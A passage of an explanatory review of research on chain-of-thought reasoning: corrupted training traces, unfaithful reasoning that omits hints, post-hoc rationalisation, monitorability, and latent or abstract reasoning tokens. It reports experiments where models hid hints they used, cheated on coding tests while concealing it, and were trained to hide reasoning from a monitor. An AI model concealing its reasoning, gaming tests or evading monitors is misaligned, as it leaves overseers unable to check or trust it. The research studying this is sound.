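| From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others on these tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised accuracy on the mazes without loops to 99.5% for the models trained on swapped traces and 89.6% for those trained on correct ones. The first group's traces remained invalid throughout.

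Correct A* steps were therefore not necessary for the gain, but its cause is less clear. The trace adds thousands of positions in which the network can compute, and it also gives the model far more text about mazes to learn from than the path alone. This comparison does not separate the two effects. An invalid trace may also hold useful information about the maze because, as *State over Tokens* (2025) argues, the tokens that carry a computation forward need not encode what a person reads in them.

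Models trained with swapped traces may have done better partly because correct traces are hard to write. A model that has learned to search the actual maze must keep track of it over thousands of tokens. Among models trained on mazes without loops, those trained with correct traces broke the required format in 36% of the traces they wrote, compared with 10% for those trained with swapped traces. Many replies also filled the 32,000-token context without reaching a solution.

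In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when some of the traces were from other mazes, then recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on both matching and mismatched traces cannot easily learn whether to rely on them.

The finding holds only weakly for a model already trained on language. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, this time with traces in English. On new mazes of the same type, it scored 99.7% after training on paths without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five test sets. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment, but the model trained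 on swapped traces looks successful only compared with Qwen without fine-tuning, which scored 1.3%. They also note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems.

### Corrupted reasoning in training data

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged this training data in different ways. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics tests.

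| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct chains of thought | 66.3 |
| Chains that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| No "wait", "but" or similar phrases | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because two of the four tests are small. One of them, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

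Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The results for random digits seem to support this, except when every digit is random. But a model trained on wrong numbers will not necessarily write wrong numbers. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears in about 37% of places (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears in only 7%. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit will still calculate correctly. When all digits are random, every digit is equally likely and the model has nothing to learn from. The collapse to 2.7% probably also reflects random final answers, since digits were replaced throughout each sample.

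Chains that reach a wrong answer also have meaningful content. Most of their steps may be sound, and even a failed attempt shows how to try an approach, check it and start again.

Training on solutions with shuffled steps removed the entire gain, although shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought did almost no harm in the experiments of Wang and Wei. Order matters when a model writes the steps because each new step can build only on text that already exists, whereas a model reading a finished solution can find the results wherever they appear. The model trained on shuffled solutions also wrote its own steps out of order, and more than 92% of its replies began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait" when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

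Later training can change the outcome again. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) compared 361 versions of the data used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given text. The versions included wrong steps with right answers, right steps with wrong answers, and errors in both, and they differed in the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted samples. Reinforcement learning after SFT could undo the effects of the corrupted reasoning. In the maze experiments, by contrast, it improved the answers but left the traces invalid.

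### Tasks that need exact intermediate values

The text must contain exact values when later steps depend on them and the model cannot recover them from the question, from the rest of the text or in a single forward pass. Garcia's problems with named variables are a clear case. LaMDA also needed exact values in the last-letter task, where it scored 77.5% when it wrote down each letter and no more than about 7% otherwise. It needed them too when it had to track a coin that some people flip and others leave alone. It got 99.6% of these problems right with a chain of thought and 50.7% with dots instead, when guessing would give 50%.

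These tasks are easy for a person, and stronger models may solve short versions without writing anything, so how much of the written reasoning is indispensable depends on the model. On MedQA, the model in the shuffling experiment could answer 74% of the questions unaided, and the shuffled words of a good explanation were often enough to prompt the right answer to the rest. On MATH-Hard, it could solve only 12% of the problems unaided, and most of the gain depended on keeping at least a few words or symbols together.

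## Where written reasoning departs from internal computation

A model can depend on its chain of thought even when that text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Researchers have mostly shown this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions the addition. They have also compared the text with the model's activations, and stopped models partway through their reasoning to see whether they already had an answer.

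### Causes that the text leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with biased prompts. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. The models often chose that letter for the new question even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the order of the options and wrote detailed arguments for whichever option they chose.

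The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that, in this design, the researchers compare similar cases that differ in the biasing feature. If that feature changes the answer but no chain of thought mentions it, the stated reasons can't be the whole cause.

The bias might have affected the answer directly through the KV cache, in which case the text made no difference. Or it might have steered the written argument, which then led to the wrong option, in which case the text did harm. We can't determine which happened from the drop in accuracy alone.

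Reasoning models also leave causes of their answers out of their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. They attributed the answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, hid it in made-up metadata in another, and in a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. They counted only cases where the model had used the hint. In one such case, Claude answered D without the hint and C with it.

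Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The texts that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

Anthropic then tested whether a model would mention hints more often if it relied more on its chain of thought. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the share of hints the model mentioned first rose by a relative 63%, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it rose by a relative 41% and levelled off at 20%.

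In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint wrongly points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish. Such text cannot improve the answer, and it misleads anyone who relies on it.

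*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful. It says the test assumes that a step-by-step narrative can capture everything a network computes. The objection is fair for the rest of the text, which may describe other influences correctly, but a text that omits a hint that changed the answer still leaves out something that determined it.

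### Contradictions and silent corrections

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar problems on ordinary prompts rather than exam questions with artificial hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. These contradictions were fairly rare but followed a pattern, which suggests that the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" for a reason that neither argument mentioned. In these cases the text at best failed to prevent a contradiction, and it made a wrong answer look well supported.

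Arcuschin and colleagues also found errors that models corrected without comment. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model writes that the longest side is 16, although it is 13, but later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two. It gives the correct perimeter of 30, not the 33 that would follow from its earlier line. The error did not affect the answer because the model got the 13 from some computation it never wrote down. Writing the 13 may still have helped, since the final addition could use it.

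On problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, models sometimes made an illogical leap and still reached the correct solution. Barez and colleagues suggest that the answer can come from memorised patterns in such cases. If so, the leap contributes nothing to the answer, though a reader may mistake it for the decisive step.

### A different method from the one described

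To find out which method a model used, researchers need evidence from inside it. One technique, circuit tracing, replaces the network's feed-forward steps with a substitute that breaks each activation pattern into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what each one responds to. Researchers then draw a graph from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the possible next tokens (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). The weight of a link from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w*ₛₜ is how strongly it influences *t* in the substitute network.

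In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model computed the sum along two parallel paths. One estimated its size, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which puts the total in the nineties. The other found the last digit, which is always 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95.

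When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Barez and colleagues point out that the model did not mention the rough estimate. It may have learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but learned a different way of adding while being trained to predict correct sums.

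The explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. If the model had written the same words first, it could have used them to get the last digit and the carry.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case where the model worked backwards. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to the answer 4. Internally, it had got 0.8 by dividing the hinted answer by 5, but it presented the number as the cosine's calculated value.

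The written 0.8 may have helped produce the final 4, but only by passing on the hint. If the hint is wrong, such a derivation does more harm than a wrong answer alone, because the model appears to have checked the hint independently.

### Text written after the answer is settled

Another way to compare the text with the computation is to interrupt the model and ask for its answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with the assistant model and eight tests from their filler experiment. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and recorded how often the model's answer differed from the one it gave after the full text.

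The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. They changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often each change led to a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake. The last column gives the gain in accuracy from the full chain of thought, in percentage points. The two ARC tests contain school science questions.

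| Test | Text cut short | Mistake inserted | Gain from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 44% | 52% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 12% | 21% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 11% | 20% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 7% | 15% | +2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 5% | 11% | +2.3 |
| ARC (Easy) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

Writing the full chain of thought changed the model's immediate answer less than 10% of the time on the last three tests, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Changing answers doesn't necessarily improve them. On LogiQA, the text changed more answers than on any other test except AQuA, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the text must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it made more answers wrong than it corrected.

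Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tests, so the original model's choice of words probably contained no useful hidden information.

On seven of the eight tests, the chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. However, their method measures whether a model's answer depends on its text, not whether the text is accurate. A more capable model may change its answer less often because it can already answer correctly without the text. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, named for this alternative explanation, re-examines the trend in other models.

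Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, repeated the early-answer test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and added two further measurements. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which more often requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

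- A probe read the model's activations up to that point. Ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that learns which of the earlier tokens to draw on.
- They interrupted the model and made it choose an option.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that the first model had settled on, or replied that the text didn't yet show one.

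On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice with high accuracy almost from the first sentence, long before the reader could. In one history question, the probe had more than 90% confidence in option B before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

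To compare the two kinds of question, they measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the text grew longer. The table gives the average difference in that rate between the reader and each of the other two methods. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
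| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its answer almost perfectly. GPT-OSS-120B's text improved much less, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that a model's text will keep pace. Model size also matters. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could decode the answer early in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text.

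If the model's answer is already fixed, the remaining text should be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The reduction depends on the confidence required. At one threshold for each test, stopping early kept 97% of the original accuracy and cut tokens by 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

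The other 3% suggest that the later text, which usually changes nothing, can occasionally catch an error. In one example, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted, with about 90% confidence, the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

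Phrases that signal a change of mind also seem to carry some information. In responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MMLU contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in other responses. But these steps didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a reader can't use a single "wait" to tell when the model changed its answer.

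### The dispute over explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought doesn't by itself explain a model's answer, because an explanation must faithfully describe every causally important factor and how it guided the decision. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 217 of them built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text didn't match the computation. Among papers on medicine, 14 of 35 did.

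Barez and colleagues also argue that the structure of transformers makes mismatches between written reasoning and internal computation likely. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the result, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and calculate the quotient, all in parallel. Its written reasoning is a single sequence, so it will usually describe only one of these routes. If the model can reach an answer by several routes, deleting a written step such as "144 = 12 × 12" may not stop it from answering that the square root of 144 is 12. They acknowledge that most of the evidence about such parallel routes comes from smaller models.

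This argument is strongest for questions that a model can answer in one forward pass. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues responded by considering longer problems. They argued that if a model can't do a task without writing, the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

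The evaluation organisation METR tested the reply in a 2025 study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR noted that the hints in Anthropic's experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. It therefore wrote 131 clues, ranging from simple to complex, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve unaided. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002 (54 + 4,002 = 4,056). Another gave it as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them.

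For each clue, METR measured how likely a model was to work it out with no chain of thought. If the chance was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then judged the chains of thought, and METR's staff checked the ones it flagged. In 21,272 runs with these clues, they found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue.

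This result supports the reply well, but METR's prompt may have made the models more open about using the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. METR reports that the result held up under a modest amount of prompting designed to make models hide their reasoning.

Comparing a chain of thought with the model's activations might show whether that particular text matches the computation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated activations into words at successive stages of a chain of thought, then trained a classifier to recognise unfaithful chains. For Qwen3, the classifier's accuracy averaged 74.9% on five datasets, compared with 57.5% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing.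 Shen and colleagues likewise got better results by comparing traced circuits with the written steps.

However, the classifiers can only be as good as the labels they learn from. Four of the five datasets come from a benchmark whose labels, according to Shen and colleagues, are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness. No one has an independent record of how the model reached each answer.

### Necessary text can omit causes

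METR's result depends on how much written reasoning must include to count as faithful. Under the looser standard, a model could pass by showing every major step, even if it never mentioned the clue. The stricter standard required the model to mention the clue, which models didn't do reliably even when the clue was complex.

In an invented example from METR, a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7 to reach 23. The text gives a false account of where the numbers came from, but it contains every step of the calculation, and the model may have needed to write 16 down.

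A cause can also influence many small choices without appearing as a step in the reasoning. The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge choices within a chain of thought while the text remains plausible. Suppose a model compares two job applicants by scoring each on five criteria and adding up the scores. Without bias, the totals would be 17 for the first applicant and 18 for the second. If a preference for the first applicant's university raises two of that person's scores by one point each, the first applicant wins 19 to 18. The model may need the written scores to calculate the totals, and may add them correctly, but the text doesn't show why two scores were higher.

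This distinction also helps explain why results on difficulty seem to conflict. Boppana and colleagues found that the text lags less behind the model's answer on harder questions. But Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often when the question was harder, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that chains of thought are consistently less useful for monitoring on harder tasks. A harder question forces the model to write out more of its working if it actually works the question out. But a simple hint is no harder to use when the question is harder, so the model can still use it without mentioning it.

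The reply from Emmons and colleagues therefore holds for intermediate results that the model can't compute in a single pass, but not for influences on the answer that need no written work, such as a professor's opinion or a preferred university. People who want to monitor models care about both complex plans, which may have to appear in the text, and simple biases, which need not.

### Training text to be more informative

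Developers could try to close these gaps by rewarding models for more informative text. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. For example, the prompt might include the remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what the model would answer without the remark, which it can do only if the reasoning correctly shows whether the remark affected the answer.

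When a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to say that a remark in the question influenced the answer, and training then favours the new version over the original. Hase and Potts found that adding this rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The simulator's accuracy on questions with such remarks rose by 35 points, measured with gpt-oss-120b and a score that also penalises claims of influence where there was none.

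The method rewards a model for reporting that it followed the professor's remark, but not for answering independently of it. A model could follow the remark as often as before and still receive full reward by reporting this, so its text could become more faithful without its answers improving.

The improvement was also narrow. Simulator accuracy rose by only 2 points on question variants written by another model, such as the same question about a different mixture of substances. The benefit did not extend to remarks that argued against an option instead of for one. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence more than influences in general.

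Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that doesn't require anyone to choose the influences in advance. It measures how much a reader can learn about the output from the chain of thought, beyond what they could learn from the prompt. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt. The reward for each output is the log of its probability after its own chain minus the log of its average probability after all the chains, with the difference divided by the output's length.

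Suppose the model writes four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the text would make no difference to it and the reward would be zero.

A model could increase this reward by developing a private code, for example by starting each chain with a word that stands for its answer. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given text. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative chains, so making the clearest chains clearer does not increase it.

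They then tested whether any part of the text affected the answer. They sampled continuations from increasingly long portions of each chain and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, only 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains contained such a passage before the training. Afterwards, 45.5% did under the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change, but the average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. On a set of ethical questions with a cue towards one answer, the share for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 24% to 32%. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both gains, so they could be due to chance.

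Other results are clearer, but they show that training can make text more informative by changing what the model does. Anwar and colleagues first trained a small coding model to pass the visible tests while hiding its cheating. After further training, the share of problems on which it cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share it properly solved rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

To find out why, they combined chains of thought from one version of the model with code written by the other. Most of the improvement came from the new chains, which the original model would also have turned into correct code. So the model had mostly switched to different reasoning that led to different programs, rather than describing its old cheating more openly. In this case, better reasoning text clearly led to better answers.

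A high reward does not prove that a chain of thought is faithful. If the first line gave the answer, a reader would learn almost everything about the output but nothing about how the model chose it.

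## Models trained to reason without readable text

Researchers also train models to reason without readable text while trying to keep the computation that such text makes possible. They do this mainly to save time and compute, because a model generates a chain of thought one token at a time. They have replaced written steps with empty tokens, vectors, a private vocabulary and repeated passes through the same layers.

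### Pause tokens

In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues trained models with a meaningless token they called a pause token. They inserted it at random places during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Then they fine-tuned the model on particular tasks, adding a fixed number of pauses after each question and ignoring the model's output until the last pause.

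A one-billion-parameter model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, but only 1 point on GSM8K's word problems. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, the results were mixed. Like dots, pauses take little extra time but cannot support a long series of dependent steps.

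Ramji and colleagues tested this version in 2026 by fine-tuning four open-weight models to answer after 128 pauses. All four scored lower than the original models on all three tests. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 82.4% to 78.6% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems.

However, the comparison is uneven because the original Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, including its working, while the version with pauses wrote only about 14 tokens besides the pauses. The result shows that 128 pauses could not replace a written solution, but it does not show that adding pauses to a short answer makes it worse.

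### Removing written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model to answer without writing its steps. They first fine-tuned it on questions with complete worked steps. Then they repeatedly deleted a few tokens from the start of the steps and trained the model further, until only the question and answer were left. For the weekday problem, the training text might shrink from "100 days are 14 weeks and 2 days, so Thursday" to "2 days, so Thursday" and finally to "Thursday".

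With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Training on the answers alone failed for numbers longer than four digits. Mistral 7B, a larger model, used the method to solve more than half of the GSM8K problems, also without writing any steps.

The trained model gets no extra positions, so it must do the work of the deleted steps in the forward passes that produce the answer. This makes it fast to run but slow to train. Ramji and colleagues needed 22 rounds of training to apply the method to Qwen3-8B. The model then scored 88.6% on MATH-500, compared with 89.8% after fine-tuning on full chains of thought, and its replies were about a ninth as long.

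### Feeding vectors back into the model

A written token returns a result to the bottom layer but can carry only about 17 bits. Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, skips the token and uses the top layer's vector as the input at the next position. Each vector adds a full pass of serial computation, as a written token does, but people can't read it.

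Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a method called Coconut, which replaces the first written reasoning step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, GPT-2 scored 16.5% without steps, 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with written steps. On ProsQA, a logic test that requires searching through a network of made-up categories, it scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

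Coconut is slow to train because each vector depends on the one before, so the model has to produce them in order. Training on written steps is faster because the whole text exists in advance and the model can process every position at once.

Later methods mostly combine vectors with text. Ramji and colleagues cite one that feeds a weighted mixture of possible tokens back into the model and another, HybridCoT (2026), that alternates between vectors and words. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes a more recent one, the Full-bandwidth Transformer, from August 2026. At each step, it blends the top layer's vector with the token the model has just written, so the model still writes text but can also pass on information that the text leaves out. With this method, a base model with one billion parameters wrote shorter chains of thought on MATH-500 with the same or better accuracy. The shortening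 disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought

Ramji and colleagues at IBM Research kept the tokens but made them unreadable. They added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary, with names such as "TOKEN_F" and random starting vectors. The trained model writes up to 128 of these abstract tokens before an ordinary response. The software blocks every other token while the model writes the abstract ones.

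Unlike pauses, abstract tokens can differ from problem to problem. Each choice among 64 tokens carries at most 6 bits, so a sequence of 128 tokens can carry up to 768 bits of results back to the bottom layer.

The model first has to learn what to do with the new tokens. Ramji and colleagues used a warm-up of three rounds, with 600,000 training examples in total. Each round has two phases:

1. The model receives a prompt, a written chain of thought, a sequence of abstract tokens and the correct response. It learns to predict the abstract tokens and the response, but a mask prevents the response from attending to the written chain. In the first round, the abstract tokens are random. In later rounds, the model chooses them itself after reading the chain.
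2. The researchers remove the written chain. The model generates abstract tokens from the prompt alone, and then trains on the prompt, those tokens and the correct response.

Because of the mask in the first phase, the response can use no more of the written chain than the vectors at the abstract tokens' positions contain. Formally, *I*(*C*; *Y* | *X*, *Z*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *H* | *X*, *Z*), where *I* measures shared information, *X* is the prompt, *C* the chain, *Z* the abstract tokens, *H* the vectors at their positions and *Y* the response. Even random tokens are useful in this phase, because their positions can attend to the chain and store parts of it. In the second phase, the model has to compute something similar from the prompt.

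Reinforcement learning then trains the model on one million attempts. The model generates several abstract sequences and responses for each prompt, and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores each response from 0 to 10. Training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely, along with their abstract sequences, and penalizes moving too far from the warmed-up model.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA consists of questions that combine several facts, and its score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. The token counts are averages and include the reasoning and the response.

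| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | HotpotQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Written steps removed gradually | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Responses only | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Written CoT | 89.8 | 1,522 | 54.8 | 679 |
| Written CoT, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Abstract CoT, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
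| Abstract CoT, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Abstract CoT, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

The full procedure came within two points of written reasoning on MATH-500 and slightly exceeded it on HotpotQA. With the larger Qwen3-32B, abstract reasoning scored 94.6% on MATH-500 and written reasoning scored 95.0%. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B scored 50.5% with abstract reasoning, using 174 tokens, and 51.5% with written reasoning, using 1,382 tokens.

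On AIME 2025, a harder mathematics test, the scores were 24.4% and 25.6%, but the model with abstract tokens still used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those can be abstract, so more than 3,300 were ordinary text in its response. The method therefore did not remove readable working from the hardest problems. Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode throughout, so they did not compare abstract tokens with the longest chains of thought these models can write.

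The model's responses to some easier problems also include working. Asked for the area and one height of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, the model wrote its abstract tokens, then stated half the perimeter (21), the area (84) and the height (12). But when asked how many five-digit multiples of 5 have digits that sum to 20, it gave the correct answer, 1,116, with no visible steps. The written solution to that problem adds two cases, 597 and 519.

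The sequence of abstract tokens matters. Shuffling it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, below the 85.8% the model reached after training on responses alone. Shuffling leaves the number of positions unchanged, so extra positions cannot account for the gain over that baseline. Cutting the sequence to 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%. Ramji and colleagues also tried vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens. Larger ones helped up to a point, and 64 worked best overall.

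After training, the model used a few abstract tokens very often and many others rarely, as people do with words. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts. The frequencies alone are not enough to establish this, because a token could also be common for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Failed attempts to teach the use of filler

The warm-up was essential to Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning alone did no better on MATH-500 than the original model. Baherwani and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to train the much larger Qwen3-235B to use ordinary filler. Training improved its accuracy, but by just as much when it answered without filler.

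They first trained the model to imitate filler replies by Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler. They varied the type of filler (counting or dots) and whether the model learned to reproduce the whole reply or only the answer. They also tried training only on problems that Opus had solved with filler. None of the combinations worked.

Imitation probably failed because the filler doesn't record what Opus computed. Opus writes the same "1 2 3 4 5" whatever the problem, and the useful computation stays in its activations. A written chain of thought, by contrast, contains intermediate results that the student can learn to produce.

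For reinforcement learning, Baherwani and colleagues had the model write filler and then an answer, and rewarded it only if the answer was exactly right. At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 32 problems. The updates acted directly only on the answer tokens, but because the answer position attends to the filler positions, they could also change how the network processed the filler, so the model could learn to use those positions.

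In one run, the model could choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words within about 30 training steps, while on arithmetic its choices were still changing late in training. It also produced new kinds of filler, such as lists of cities. Its choices were a poor guide to which filler improved accuracy. After 114 steps on multiplication, NATO words lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while counting raised it by 2.0. Over the same period, accuracy with neither filler nor solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, so the model had mainly become better at multiplying.

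Baherwani and colleagues also tried to make the model hide reasoning about one question inside its text about another. They gave it two word problems at once and rewarded it for solving the second while devoting as small a share of its text to it as possible. The model lowered that share by writing more about the first problem. Deleting the text about the first problem did not affect its answers to the second, so that text contained no hidden reasoning.

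In another version, a monitor penalised the model if its text about the first problem contained anything relevant to the second. The model solved 96.5% of the second problems. This fell to 94.4% when the researchers removed the text about the first problem, but recovered fully when they replaced that text with a single random token. The model had come to depend on having some text there, regardless of its content.

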